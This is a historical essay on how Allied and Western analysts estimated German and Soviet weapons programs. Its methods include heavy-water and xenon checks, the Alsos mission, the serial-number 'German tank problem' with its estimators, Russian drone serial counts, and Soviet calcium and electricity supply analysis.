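Popp and colleagues give figures for comparing Norsk Hydro's output with what a bomb needed. The first American heavy-water reactor held about 6,300 kilograms of heavy water, which Norsk Hydro would have needed 35 months to produce at its best rate. The reactor ran at 300 kilowatts. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, so this one would have made less than a quarter of a gram a day and needed about 73 years to make the 6 kilograms for one bomb. Houghton's claim that Norsk Hydro at full capacity could easily have supplied an aggressive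 bomb program is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

Allied analysts could not have made this calculation with confidence in 1942, because that reactor did not start until 1944. But the heavy water's destinations gave them a clue. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, says that a senior Norwegian at the plant told the British that all shipments went to two addresses, Heisenberg's future institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig. Small deliveries to an academic institute look like supplies for experiments.

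Popp and colleagues think the Germans measured their graphite correctly and were sensible to choose heavy water, because German graphite contained more impurities than American graphite. The common view is that they chose heavy water because of a measurement error. An American who assumed that any serious program would use graphite, or that a program using heavy water must be aiming at a bomb, would have misread the evidence.

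The Allies attacked the plant anyway. Three commando raids and a strike by 140 B-17 bombers targeted it between October 1942 and February 1944, according to Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues in *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of reviews of the book Houghton based on his dissertation. The attacks made sense as a precaution, but they made the plant's output harder to interpret as a sign of German progress, because low output after a raid might mean only that the raid had worked.

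### Electricity, air and river water

In the summer of 1942 Bush tried to find a German bomb plant through its electricity use. His staff looked for large additions to German power stations and found none big enough. In September he gave up on the method, reasoning that a plant could draw on the existing grid. National electricity totals would not have helped much either. By the end of the war Oak Ridge, where the Americans enriched uranium, used about 2.7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, close to 1% of American electricity. Germany generated about 85 billion in 1943, so a copy of Oak Ridge would have taken about 3%. Analysts could easily miss that in a national total, though not at a single site if they knew where to look.

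In 1944 American aircraft sampled the air over Germany for radioactive xenon, a gas that uranium produces when it splits. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it escapes when workers dissolve used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. The crews found none. Investigators also tested water from the Rhine, because a large river-cooled reactor, like the American ones at Hanford in Washington state, would make the water downstream slightly radioactive. They found no sign of one. After the war the Americans used aircraft in a similar way to collect fallout from Soviet tests.

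Both tests had limits. The gas loses half its radioactivity in about five days, so a small or distant source could escape notice, and the Rhine samples covered only one river system. The tests looked for signs of plutonium production and could not have found a uranium enrichment plant, because enrichment does not split atoms and releases no fission gases. Electricity use was a better clue to enrichment. The search for missing physicists was simple but valuable because it covered both routes to a bomb.

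### Why the British doubted first

By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Their intelligence networks in Germany and neutral countries were better than the Americans', and their codebreakers had read thousands of German messages without finding compelling evidence of a bomb project. The Americans received this conclusion second-hand, and Joshua Rovner notes in his roundtable review that they gave the codebreakers' finding less weight because they had no direct access to the source.

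Leslie Groves, the Army general who ran the Manhattan Project, also took over atomic intelligence in the autumn of 1943. In January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal Sir John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington, that he agreed a German atomic weapon was unlikely. But he would not treat this as final until someone had "explained away" both the early interest of German scientists and the reports that Germany had enough raw material.

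Groves would have been hard to satisfy. Germany did have uranium, and its scientists had been interested. Both facts also fitted a small reactor project, and more evidence that Germany lacked bomb factories would not have changed them. He needed the Germans' documents to find out what they were using the uranium for.

His caution was also practical, since wrongly believing in a German bomb would waste some effort, while wrongly dismissing one might mean losing London. Rovner accepts this reasoning but points out that it led to some poor analysis. When German scientists published on subjects that the Americans censored, Groves and others suspected that the Germans were faking carelessness to mislead them. Both publishing and not publishing then counted as signs of a program, so they could no longer learn anything from the journals.

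American officials relaxed somewhat during 1944. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany, but in June he described the race in the past tense. The Americans still kept building the bomb at full speed, and Groves had little reason to hurry a finding that would have removed the project's original justification.

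### The Alsos mission

The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* recounts that in 1943 General George Marshall, the chief of staff, approved a plan to send a team of scientists and soldiers into occupied Italy to investigate the German bomb program. The team later followed the Allied armies into France and Germany. Colonel Boris Pash commanded the mission, and its scientific head was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who had known Heisenberg since the 1920s. The Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014) says that Groves was furious when he found out that the mission's code name, Alsos, is Greek for "grove".

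The decisive evidence came from Strasbourg in November 1944. The German physicists whom Pash caught there told their interrogators nothing useful, but Goudsmit read the papers they had left behind and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time. According to Big Think, the papers also confirmed what the British physicist Reginald Jones had already told Goudsmit, that Heisenberg had moved his laboratory to Hechingen, in southwest Germany.

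Even Goudsmit wanted further proof. The papers came from one university, and a secret program might not have informed the physicists there. Groves appears to have remained unsure until the spring of 1945, when the mission seized laboratories, uranium ore, thousands of documents and most of the leading scientists. By then the mission also aimed to keep all of this from the Soviets. On 15 March, American bombers attacked the uranium works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. The works belonged to the company of Nikolaus Riehl, who later worked for the Soviets at Elektrostal.

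The mission was right about the scale of the German project but underrated what the Germans knew. Goudsmit told the Senate, according to Time, that leading German physicists had thought atomic weapons "a hundred years away". Yet a German army report of February 1942 had discussed the element we now call plutonium as a possible explosive. Big Think also goes too far in saying the Strasbourg papers showed that the Germans did not realise how to refine uranium-235. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth had tried one method of enrichment from 1939 to 1941 and then turned to centrifuges. After the war, an American centrifuge expert judged that they had seen the method's potential but were far behind the point the Americans had reached when they stopped their own centrifuge work at the end of 1943.

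### What the Germans had understood

The Farm Hall transcripts, which became public in 1992, are useful because the ten interned scientists did not know anyone was listening. Heisenberg, who at first disbelieved the news of Hiroshima, told the others that the Foreign Office had asked him about a year earlier whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and that he had answered "No" with complete conviction. When he told the story again later, he said he had answered that it was possible.

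That change affects how far the recordings can be trusted, because after Hiroshima the scientists had an interest in appearing more competent or more principled than they had been. Their first reactions are therefore better evidence than their later explanations. Heisenberg claimed at Farm Hall that he had "always known" a bomb could be made with uranium-235 and fast neutrons, but he did not indicate since when. Walker attributes his ignorance to temporary confusion. Popp and colleagues think he had never tried to calculate how much uranium a bomb needed, since his job was to design a reactor. Plokhy, however, says that in December 1939 Heisenberg put the amount at hundreds of tons. If so, he had made an estimate, but it was large enough to rule out a bomb.

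Either version helps to explain why Germany did not build the factories. Governments are unlikely to build enormous plants for a weapon that their best physicist has not shown to be possible. Nobody in Germany had written an equivalent of the paper in which Frisch and Peierls argued that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235.

### A success, or a late discovery?

Houghton considers the American effort a great success and credits Groves's control of it. Before Groves took over, scientists had tried to run intelligence themselves, with poor results. Two of them, Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, proposed in the autumn of 1942 that Weisskopf go to Zurich and kidnap Heisenberg. Military officials rejected the idea, which Weisskopf later called "harebrained". Groves brought the scientists and officers under one authority, settled their disputes and got the answer within about a year.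 Houghton contrasts this with the scattered American effort after the war, which failed to predict the Soviet bomb.

The reviewers in the roundtable are unconvinced. Timothy McDonnell argues that the Americans could be confident only after an invasion gave them access to German laboratories, and that no reorganisation could have given them similar access to Soviet ones. Rovner observes that agencies with wider duties may have sensed the truth months before Strasbourg, while a unit that existed only to find a German bomb program had reason to keep believing in one. Nancy Gallagher adds that putting one man in charge can spread his biases through the whole organisation.

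The dates support the reviewers, since the British had reached the right conclusion about a year before Goudsmit did, without capturing any laboratories. Houghton's claim that the amateurs had achieved little is better supported, and Groves did put physicists at the front, where they could read what the soldiers captured. But Alsos mostly confirmed what the British already believed, adding proof strong enough for someone who had refused to accept anything less.

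### How much evidence of absence is enough

Failing to find a trace of a program is stronger evidence against the program when the trace would have been more likely to turn up if the program existed. Suppose, for illustration, that a German bomb program had seemed as likely as not, and that the Allies ran four checks, each with an 80% chance of detecting it and no chance of a false alarm. Each negative result would be five times as probable without a program as with one. If the checks were independent, four negatives would give a likelihood ratio of 625 and cut the probability of a program from 50% to about 0.16%.

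The Allies' checks for a German bomb program were probably not fully independent. If there was a 2% chance that the Germans had hidden a program well enough to defeat every check at once, adding more checks of the same kind could not bring the probability of a hidden program below about 2%. To go lower, the Allies needed evidence that the same concealment could not defeat, such as captured papers.

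Whether 2% is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If missing a German bomb would have been a thousand times worse than keeping up the search, it made sense to go on searching until the probability fell below about 0.1%. Groves was therefore right to keep looking in 1944. He could also have told his superiors that a German bomb was very unlikely, since the need for precautions was no reason to raise the estimate. The threshold is higher when acting on a false alarm would do great harm. Rovner's example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where belief in a program that did not exist led to a war.

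The same silence can become stronger evidence over time. In 1942 the Allies did not know how large a bomb program had to be, so a German one might have been small enough to hide. By mid-1944 the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, and anyone who knew that could see how much a German equivalent would have had to conceal. But this argument works only for observers who are well placed to detect such a program. German intelligence apparently knew nothing of Oak Ridge, so an analyst in Berlin could have wrongly concluded from a similar silence that the Americans had no bomb program.

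## Counting output from serial numbers and captured equipment

The analysts at the American embassy in London based their close estimate of German tank output on factory markings. German factories marked nearly every part with some combination of the maker's name, the date and a serial number. The army used the markings to trace faulty parts to a factory and to order the right spares, so removing them would have caused it real trouble.

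### Reading the markings

The embassy team started with tyres in 1943 because British experts had already recorded the markings on about 2,000 of them, taken from aircraft shot down over Britain and from supply dumps in North Africa. Ruggles and Brodie explain that each tyre had a serial number and two letters for the date. Manufacturers and dealers used the letters so that they could tell a tyre's age without the customer knowing, not for wartime security.

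The analysts guessed that one letter stood for the month and the other for the year, so the month letter should take twelve values. Where a company numbered its tyres in one rising series, sorting them by number also put the month letters in order. For smaller samples, the analysts had to guess the word behind the code. Dunlop's letters, from January to December, were "Dunlop Arbeit" spelled backwards, and Semperit used A to L. Continental, the largest company, was harder to decode. Its letters could spell Braunschweig, the city of its head office, but they were out of order when the analysts sorted the tyres by number. Either the company gave each month a separate band of numbers, or it had scrambled the word. With a larger sample, the analysts found that the gaps between one month's numbers and the next varied no more than the gaps within a month. They concluded that the series was continuous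 and the company had scrambled the word.

Analysts could use the dates to work out monthly output from the serial numbers. If a company's April tyres were numbered from about 410,000 to 431,000, for example, it made about 21,000 that month.

The sample was only about 0.3% of the tyres Germany had made, and it was biased toward aircraft tyres. These made up 15% of production but almost 60% of the sample, because so many came from aircraft shot down over England. Once the team separated them from truck tyres, each large company's share of the sample matched its share of production as estimated from the serial numbers. This was a good sign, because how often a company's tyres turned up is separate evidence from how high its serial numbers ran.

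Tank serial numbers were more complicated. All the factories making one type of tank shared a series, and a central authority gave each factory blocks of numbers within it. When a factory changed models, it skipped to the next round hundred and left the rest of the old hundred unused. An analyst who assumed that every number up to the highest had been used would therefore have counted tanks that never existed.

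To measure these gaps, the analysts looked at the last two digits of about 1,200 chassis numbers, most of them from captured papers such as log books and repair records. For the Mark II tank, 42% of the numbers fell in the first quarter of their hundred, 33% in the second, 15% in the third and 10% in the last. If the factories had used every number, each quarter would have held about 25%. A rough correction is to assume that factories always used the first quarter completely. Every 100 tanks in the sample would then correspond to 168 available numbers (4 × 42), so the factories had used about 60% of them. The same arithmetic gives about 83% for the Mark III.

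The analysts then checked the total against other parts. Engine numbers gave a separate estimate. Gearbox numbers were more useful, because the gearboxes in each type of tank were numbered in only one or two unbroken series. After allowing for replacement gearboxes, the team could update its figures from one or two new tanks. By January 1945 it knew the November 1944 output of the Panther, or Mark V.

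The markings also helped identify factories, which mattered to the air forces choosing targets. After 1940 the Germans replaced makers' names with three-letter codes, but Krupp's Magdeburg works filed its name off the old nameplate and stamped the code on. When a test V-2 rocket fell in Sweden, the analysts found a small inspector's stamp, number 109, on its exhaust nozzle. They had seen that stamp on artillery shells with the maker's code "aux". Other inspectors' stamps linked that code to an older trademark of Polte, a Magdeburg ammunition firm. German evidence after the war confirmed that Polte had made the part.

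### From the highest number to a total

The method's basic mathematics is now a standard classroom exercise called the German tank problem. A factory numbers its tanks from 1 to N, soldiers capture k of them at random, and the highest captured number is m. The task is to estimate N.

The N − k tanks that nobody captured fall into k + 1 stretches. One lies below the lowest captured number, one lies between each neighbouring pair, and one lies above the highest. Since the captures are random, no stretch is special, and each contains (N − k)/(k + 1) tanks on average. Counting up to the highest captured number takes in all k captured tanks and k of the stretches, so on average

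m = k + k(N − k)/(k + 1) = k(N + 1)/(k + 1).

Solving for N gives the estimator

N = m(1 + 1/k) − 1.

The estimate is thus the highest number seen, m, plus the average gap below it, m/k − 1, where k is the number of captured tanks. *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) derives the same result from the probability of each possible maximum. The probability that the maximum is m equals the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 tanks from the m − 1 lower numbers, divided by the number of ways to choose k tanks from all N.

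The highest captured serial number alone is a poor estimate of the total. It is the value of N that makes the sample most probable, but *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018) points out that it is biased downward, since it can never exceed the true total and usually falls short. Adding the average gap corrects this. Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II* compares the methods on an invented sample of 15 tanks out of 271, the highest numbered 242. Doubling the median gives 231 and doubling the mean gives 237, both impossible because tank 242 has been captured. The average-gap formula gives 257.

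The formula works only if the numbers start at 1 and run without gaps, and if every tank is equally likely to be in the sample. The total must also stay fixed while soldiers collect the numbers, so analysts need a separate estimate for each batch if the factory is still producing. *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022) describes the wartime task as repeated estimation within blocks of numbers. Clark and colleagues show that if the first number is unknown, an analyst can estimate N = s(1 + 2/(k − 1)) − 1, where s is the difference between the highest and lowest captured numbers. For the invented sample this gives 272, which is almost exactly right, but only by luck, and the method leaves out useful information when the first number is known.

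The formula works with few captured tanks. Its variance is (N − k)(N + 1)/(k(k + 2)), so the typical error is roughly N/k. If the true total is 342, the typical error is about 57 with five random captures and about 16 with twenty. Sample size matters much more than the fraction of all tanks sampled, so 0.3% of Germany's tyres could be enough.

Ruggles and Brodie added the average gap to the highest number in one important case, but they spent most of their effort on codes, blocks and gaps, which the classroom problem leaves out. Scientific American therefore overstates the formula's role when it claims that the Allied mathematicians used "precisely this method". The statistician Leo Goodman published the formal theory only in 1952.

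### Counting Panthers from their wheels

They used the average gap for the Panther tank. Shortly before the Normandy landings of June 1944, army intelligence heard rumours that Germany was making Panthers in large numbers. The analysts had two to examine. They estimated that one, captured by the Russians, was assembled in March 1943 and the other in February 1944. Ruggles and Brodie write that the later tank came from Sicily, but the fighting there ended in August 1943, so it presumably came from mainland Italy.

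The analysts counted 48 wheels with rubber tyres on a Panther, and each tyre bore the number of the mould that had shaped it. They knew from earlier work on tyres that companies numbered their moulds from 1. All 48 tyres on the tank from Russia came from one factory, and their mould numbers ran from 1 to 9, each appearing between three and eight times. If the factory had used a tenth mould as much as the others, the chance that none of the 48 tyres came from it would have been 0.9 to the power of 48, or about 0.6%, so the factory almost certainly had nine moulds.

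The tyres on the later tank came from three companies. For one of them, the analysts had about 20 tyres, and the highest mould number was 77. The formula gives 77 × (1 + 1/20) − 1, or about 80, which was their estimate. One mould makes many tyres, so the same number can turn up twice, which cannot happen with captured tanks. Allowing for this changes the estimate by about one mould.

They also worked out how wrong the estimate could be. It was at most 4% too high, because at least 77 moulds existed. It could have been too low by more, but if the company had owned 88 moulds, the chance that 20 random tyres would all come from the first 77 was (77/88)^20, or about 1 in 14. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (France, 2026) gives a general form of this check. To be 95% confident of an upper limit, the analyst multiplies the highest number by 20^(1/k), where k is the number of items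 sampled. For the Panther's moulds, the limit is about 89.

The team used two methods to estimate Panther production from the number of wheel moulds. British wheel makers told them how many tyres a mould could produce, so they estimated the capacity of all the moulds, subtracted a share for replacement wheels and worked out how many tanks the rest would equip. They also counted the moulds for the Mark III, IV and VI tanks, whose output they already knew from serial numbers, and applied the ratio of tanks to moulds to the Panther. Assuming the wheel makers were working at full capacity, both methods gave about 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, compared with 276 in the German records.

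The 2% error was smaller than the method could reliably achieve. The mould count alone could easily have been 5% off, and German production rates may have differed from British ones, so some errors probably cancelled out. But the army mainly needed to know whether it would meet the Panther in large numbers, and an estimate that was 20% or 30% off would have given the same answer.

### How the estimates compared with the records

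The table compares the embassy's monthly tank figures with the joint figures of American and British intelligence agencies and the records of Albert Speer's ministry.

| Month | Serial numbers | Agencies | German records | Error factor, serial numbers | Error factor, agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 | 1.39 | 8.2 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 | 0.90 | 5.7 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 | 0.96 | 4.5 |

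The comparison is slightly unfair to the agencies. Their figures date from 10 August 1942, before the embassy team had begun its work, and the team could use equipment captured later. But these differences could hardly account for errors this large. When the team issued its first tank report, the accepted estimate of all German tanks built so far was about 40,000, while the serial numbers implied no more than 14,000. The accepted estimate of the production rate for 1942 was about 18,000 tanks a year, while the team's was 3,400. Ruggles and Brodie blamed the overestimates on a myth of German invincibility that propagandists had built on the quick victories in Poland and France.

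The agencies were no better at estimating tyre output, which they put at between 900,000 and 1.2 million a month. The estimate from serial numbers was 175,500 a month for early 1943, 6% below the average of 186,100 in the records for that year. Its errors partly cancelled, because the estimate for truck and car tyres was 8% too low and the one for aircraft tyres was 8% too high. For trucks, the serial-number estimate for 1942 was 97,300, which is 22% above the 79,827 in the records, though the ministry may have counted only military trucks. The agencies estimated about 200,000 trucks.

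Analysts also used markings to answer questions other than how much Germany produced. At one point in the war, prisoners and ground reports suggested that Germany was short of ammunition, which would have made its ammunition factories a good target. Every round bore its exact date of assembly, so the team could measure how long ammunition took to reach the front. For most types, the delay was long enough to show that stocks were adequate. Local transport problems turned out to have caused the shortages, and the air planners rejected ammunition factories as a target.

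### Where the counts went wrong

The worst tank estimates were for assault guns, which were guns mounted on tank chassis. The team's figures were 18% too low for 1940 and 1941, 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943. Field teams had neglected assault guns, including one collector with a reputation for being "Panther-happy", and the analysts had no examples at all of many types. The analysts knew the figures were doubtful. They had made a separate estimate from the markings on the guns themselves, which gave about the right level, but they never adopted it.

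The analysts made a different mistake with the V-1 flying bomb. The serial numbers on finished bombs followed a system too complicated to work out from the sample they had, so they counted components such as fuel controls instead. This worked at first. They estimated that Germany had built 13,000 bombs before the first launch against England, and German documents and interviews later suggested about 12,000. But their estimate of 18,000 for June and July 1944 was probably at least three times too high. Component factories were keeping to a plan of 6,000 bombs a month, while a shortage of sheet metal probably held assembly to 3,000 a month at most.

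The components gave consistent figures, which made the estimate look more reliable than it was. If every component factory was following the same plan, their numbers would agree whether or not anyone was assembling the bombs. The number of launches was a better check because it depended on finished bombs, and it contradicted the estimate. The analysts noticed the difference but could not explain it during the war. The Panther estimate had rested on a similar assumption, that the wheels would be fitted to finished tanks, which happened to be correct.

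The first V-2 count, which the analysts presented as a minimum, was 670 rockets up to 15 September 1944. The true number was about 1,900. The analysts missed most of the rockets because Germany had used many early ones in tests, numbered them in a separate series, and never fired them at England or Belgium, where the Allies collected the wreckage. The team's later estimates, which covered only new production, were never more than 17% off, and two of the four were exactly right. The most complete study used only 25 rockets.

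Every large error on Ruggles and Brodie's chart of their individual estimates, which leaves out the V-1, was an underestimate. This is expected when the main danger is missing a whole series or model. An analyst can look for unused numbers inside a series, as the team did with the tank chassis, but has no data on a series that never reaches the battlefield.

### The same problem with Russian drones

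Serial numbers are still useful in the war in Ukraine, where Russia attacks with the Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed-136 drone. Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia's Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023) describes wreckage from October 2023 with the serial number Ы421. Wreckage from July had the number Ы002, and wreckage from August had Ы089. The article concludes that Russia had probably built at least 420 of these drones since early July, a minimum of about 3.5 a day.

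The formula does not fit these three serial numbers, because it assumes a random sample from one fixed total and the factory was still producing drones. When Ы002 fell, the later drones may not have existed yet. Using the formula anyway gives 421 × (1 + 1/3) − 1, or about 560.

The floor was probably far below actual production. Kyiv Independent's *Russia ramps up production of Shahed drones, decoys at Tatarstan plant* (2024) reports CNN's figure of 2,738 drones made at the factory in 2023. If the Ы series had continued at 3.5 a day, it would have reached only about 640 by the end of the year. Some of the difference may be drones that Russia had built but not yet used, and some may have had other letters. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* distinguishes M, Ы and К series, the last two of which appeared during 2023. As with the V-2, an observer who follows one series can miss production in another.

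Later counts agree better. A drone that attacked Kharkiv in December 2024 had the number Ы11934. *Shahed production in Russia hits 2,000 drones monthly* (Polonska, 2024) reports an estimate of about 10,000 drones for the year, assuming Russia issued the numbers without gaps. This fits CNN's figure of 5,760 for the first nine months if production rose sharply in the autumn. *Ukraine downs 30,000th Shahed* (Polonska, 2025) reports that the number had reached Ы30000 by July 2025, an increase of about 18,000 in under seven months.

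### Combining serial numbers with other evidence

The formula gives a single estimate, but a commander may care more about the chance that the enemy has more than some dangerous number of tanks. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) shows how to calculate this. The analyst first assigns each possible total n a prior probability, based on what is already known. If n is at least m, the chance of drawing the observed serial numbers in the order they turned up is 1/[n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1)]. If n is less than m, the chance is zero. The analyst then multiplies each prior probability by this chance and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the updated probabilities.

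In Simon's example, soldiers capture tanks 15, 14 and 3, and the analyst begins by treating every total from 0 to 35 as equally likely. After the captures, the median estimate is 19, which matches the formula, and the most probable totals, 15 to 25, have a combined probability of at least 80%. The chance of more than 30 tanks is about 6.6%. The true number was 20. Raising the upper limit from 35 to 70 moves the median only to 20 but raises the top of the range from 25 to 29. After nine more captures, the range shrinks to 19 or 20.

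A few captures would have overturned even a strong belief that German tank output was high. Suppose a month's 342 tanks were numbered from 1 to 342 and soldiers captured three of them. If the true output had been 1,550, as the agencies thought, the chance that three random captures would all be numbered 342 or lower would be about 1 in 90. An analyst who had thought 1,550 ten times as likely as 342 would now think 342 about nine times as likely as 1,550.

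These probabilities depend on the assumption of random capture. Simon gives the example of older tanks serving on fronts where enemy tanks are harder to capture, which would make low numbers scarce in the sample. In 1954 Goodman published a test of whether the captured numbers are spread evenly over the range. It would not have detected the error in the first V-2 estimate, because a sample can be spread evenly over one series of numbers while another series is missing. Only outside evidence could have helped there, and the Bayesian method gives analysts a way to include such evidence.

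### How to defeat the method

A government can defeat the count by giving each item a random number from a list much longer than its output, so that neither the highest number nor the gaps reveal anything about the total. But a mechanic could then no longer find the right part by looking up a range of chassis numbers, and the army would need a table linking each number to a factory and date. Simon suggests that the manufacturer instead hide the real markings among false ones.

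The Germans only partly hid their production, because they disguised the makers' names but left the serial numbers in order. Skipping numbers is also weak protection, since the embassy team could measure the gaps in the chassis series. Stamping inflated numbers on weapons that the enemy is likely to capture would mislead analysts more, though the faker would also have to change the numbers on the gearboxes and wheels to match.

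The easiest defence against this method is to keep the product out of the other side's hands. A government still building its first atomic bomb has no finished bombs for an enemy to capture. Counting AI chips this way would require ordered serial numbers and a representative sample of the chips.

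## Estimating capacity from materials, electricity and emissions

Western analysts could estimate how much atomic bomb material the Soviet Union was able to make by looking at the supplies its plants consumed and the waste they released, even though the analysts had no captured bombs with serial numbers to read.

### The logic of a material balance

A plant needs a certain amount of each ingredient for every unit it makes, so the scarcest ingredient limits its output. Making uranium metal from uranium fluoride takes about a third of a ton of calcium per ton of uranium, because each uranium atom needs two calcium atoms to strip away its fluorine. A plant with 30 tons of calcium therefore cannot make more than about 90 tons of uranium. In general,

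maximum output = (deliveries + stocks − other uses) ÷ minimum input per unit.

Actual output is usually below this limit, since plants waste some of what they use and may run short of other inputs. An analyst who wants an estimate instead of a limit has to judge how far below. The limit holds only if the analyst has counted every supplier and stockpile.

The same calculation works for waste. If a plant releases a known amount of gas for every ton it produces, an analyst can measure the gas and calculate the output.

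### Calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the Bitterfeld plant told the Americans in Berlin that it had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day for the Soviets. By mid-January the analysts knew that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, so pure that the plant would have to distil it. Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* describes how he and his colleagues in American atomic intelligence turned that figure into an estimate of reactors.

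They first looked for ordinary uses. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons of calcium a month for radio tubes, at only 95% purity, and about 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. The German navy and air force had bought a calcium compound for inflating balloons. In the United States only two companies made the metal, and they sold three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses. None of these customers needed anything like 30 tons a month of distilled calcium. Frank Spedding, an expert on uranium metal at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, explained that a producer of reactor fuel would. Calcium for reactor fuel has to be extremely pure because traces of boron absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor.

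The Soviets planned a similar calcium plant at home. Engineers at Bitterfeld drew up the plans, which implied an output of 25 tons of distilled calcium a month. The analysts estimated that this was enough to make 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, or 600 to 720 tons a year. Their estimate assumed 2 to 2.4 tons of uranium per ton of calcium, below the chemical maximum of about 3, so it allowed for waste. Two American reactors of the Hanford type, each running at 250 megawatts, would need about 500 tons a year, plus 200 tons for the first loading.

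The numbers therefore fitted the two plutonium reactors that the analysts had noticed and dismissed in 1947. Each ton of used fuel would contain 200 to 400 grams of plutonium, or 100 to 200 kilograms a year in total. Two such reactors running continuously would make about 137 kilograms a year, at 0.75 grams per megawatt per day, which is within that range.

The analysts thought the supply of uranium ore limited how much uranium metal the Soviets could make. In June 1947 they estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide on hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve, which two Hanford-type reactors would have used up in about five years. By mid-1949 they thought the Soviets had 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but only enough ore for probably 850 tons and at most 1,320.

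The ore figure covered only the deposits that Western analysts knew about, so it was a minimum for Soviet ore, but the analysts treated it as a maximum. The calcium figure came from box-by-box shipping lists that a British agent was sending out of the plant. It was still logical to prefer the ore figure, because it was the lower of the two and the scarcer ingredient limits production. The calcium also did not prove that the Soviets had uranium to go with it, since a country short of ore would have ended up with spare calcium too.

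The mid-1949 estimate was a single 250-megawatt graphite reactor or, alternatively, a heavy-water reactor. In 1956 the CIA learned that the first Soviet reactor had been a 100-megawatt graphite one, and that others had brought the total to perhaps 700 or 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s. The 1949 figure was 2.5 times the first reactor's actual power, while the 500 megawatts that analysts had inferred from calcium in 1947 was about two-thirds of the later total. Lowenhaupt considers the quantities "not too bad", even though the same estimates put the first Soviet test too late. He thinks the analysts should have followed up a remark in the Bitterfeld plans that the feed plant for the calcium works could be doubled.

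The analysts also missed a clue in the purity requirements. Graphite reactors need much purer uranium than heavy-water reactors do, so a country planning only heavy-water reactors would have had little reason to demand such pure calcium. The analysts knew this, but they assumed the Soviets might use pure uranium in both types of reactor, as the Americans did.

Stockpiles and possible substitutes also complicated the estimates. When Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium between July 1948 and August 1949, Lowenhaupt's group supposed that the Soviets had opened their own distillation plant, which he still believes was correct. An analyst who took shipments as a direct measure of activity would have concluded that the Soviet program had stalled. When Bitterfeld began distilling again, the group assumed that the extra calcium was going into stocks. It also spent a great deal of effort on reports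 that the Soviets might switch from calcium to magnesium, as the Americans had done because it was cheaper. Calcium shipments would then have been of little use for estimating activity, but the switch was a false lead.

### The power control room in the Urals

The calcium was a clue to plutonium production, because the reactors that made plutonium ran on uranium metal. The Soviets also enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, pumping a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The pumps use a lot of electricity, and a plant's output is proportional to the power it consumes. Vannevar Bush had not known where to look for a German plant in 1942, but by the late 1950s the CIA had located a Soviet diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk in the Urals and wanted to know how much power reached it.

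One group of CIA analysts estimated the region's total electricity generation and subtracted what ordinary customers used. With this method, a modest percentage error in a large number becomes a large percentage error in the remainder. Suppose a region generates 5,000 megawatts and its ordinary customers use 4,000, give or take 10%. The remainder is 1,000 megawatts, give or take 400, or 40%.

Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, tried to trace the power lines to the plant. Soviet censors removed anything useful from articles about the Urals grid, but in August 1958 he found in the popular magazine *Ogonëk* a photograph of the region's control room in Sverdlovsk. Lowenhaupt recalls in *The Decryption of a Picture* that the wall behind the operators held a diagram of the whole network. Somebody had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had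 cropped the edges.

Reeves recognised one panel as the Kama hydroelectric station because its power lines were arranged as in a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. Other publications described the lines that ran from Kama to a substation near Sverdlovsk and on towards Chelyabinsk, so he could identify the panels along that route. He guessed that certain dots stood for generators, which gave eight at one power station and five at another. A British delegation had counted the same numbers on a visit in 1957.

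The picture did not show the power lines to the enrichment plant. Reeves found a Soviet book on forty years of electricity in the Urals, which gave the length of a new line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. He measured that distance along the railway on a map and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk. Photographs from a balloon that the Americans recovered near Iceland showed that the line bypassed the industrial city on the way. The power station at Nizhnyaya Tura therefore existed to supply the enrichment plant and a mysterious atomic site nearby. Reeves used 103 Soviet publications, reports from 11 returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

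In April 1959 he concluded that seven 110-kilovolt lines and three 220-kilovolt lines supplied the plant with 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%, about half of what Oak Ridge was using. At that rate, the plant would use 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours in a full year, more than three times what Oak Ridge had used at the end of the war.

Lowenhaupt had wanted aerial photographs of such plants for a decade. In the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, he recalls a proposal to fly a B-25 bomber from Iran over the Urals and ditch it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea, which the Secretary of State rejected in December 1949. In July 1959 a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk. Reeves's estimate was about 10% high, which implies that the plant drew roughly 910 megawatts, within his range of 850 to 1,150. His figure for the plutonium site at Kyshtym, 150 megawatts plus or minus 30%, could not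 be checked because clouds covered the site. The U-2 result is a much better estimate but still an outside one, and the comparison uses no Soviet operating records.

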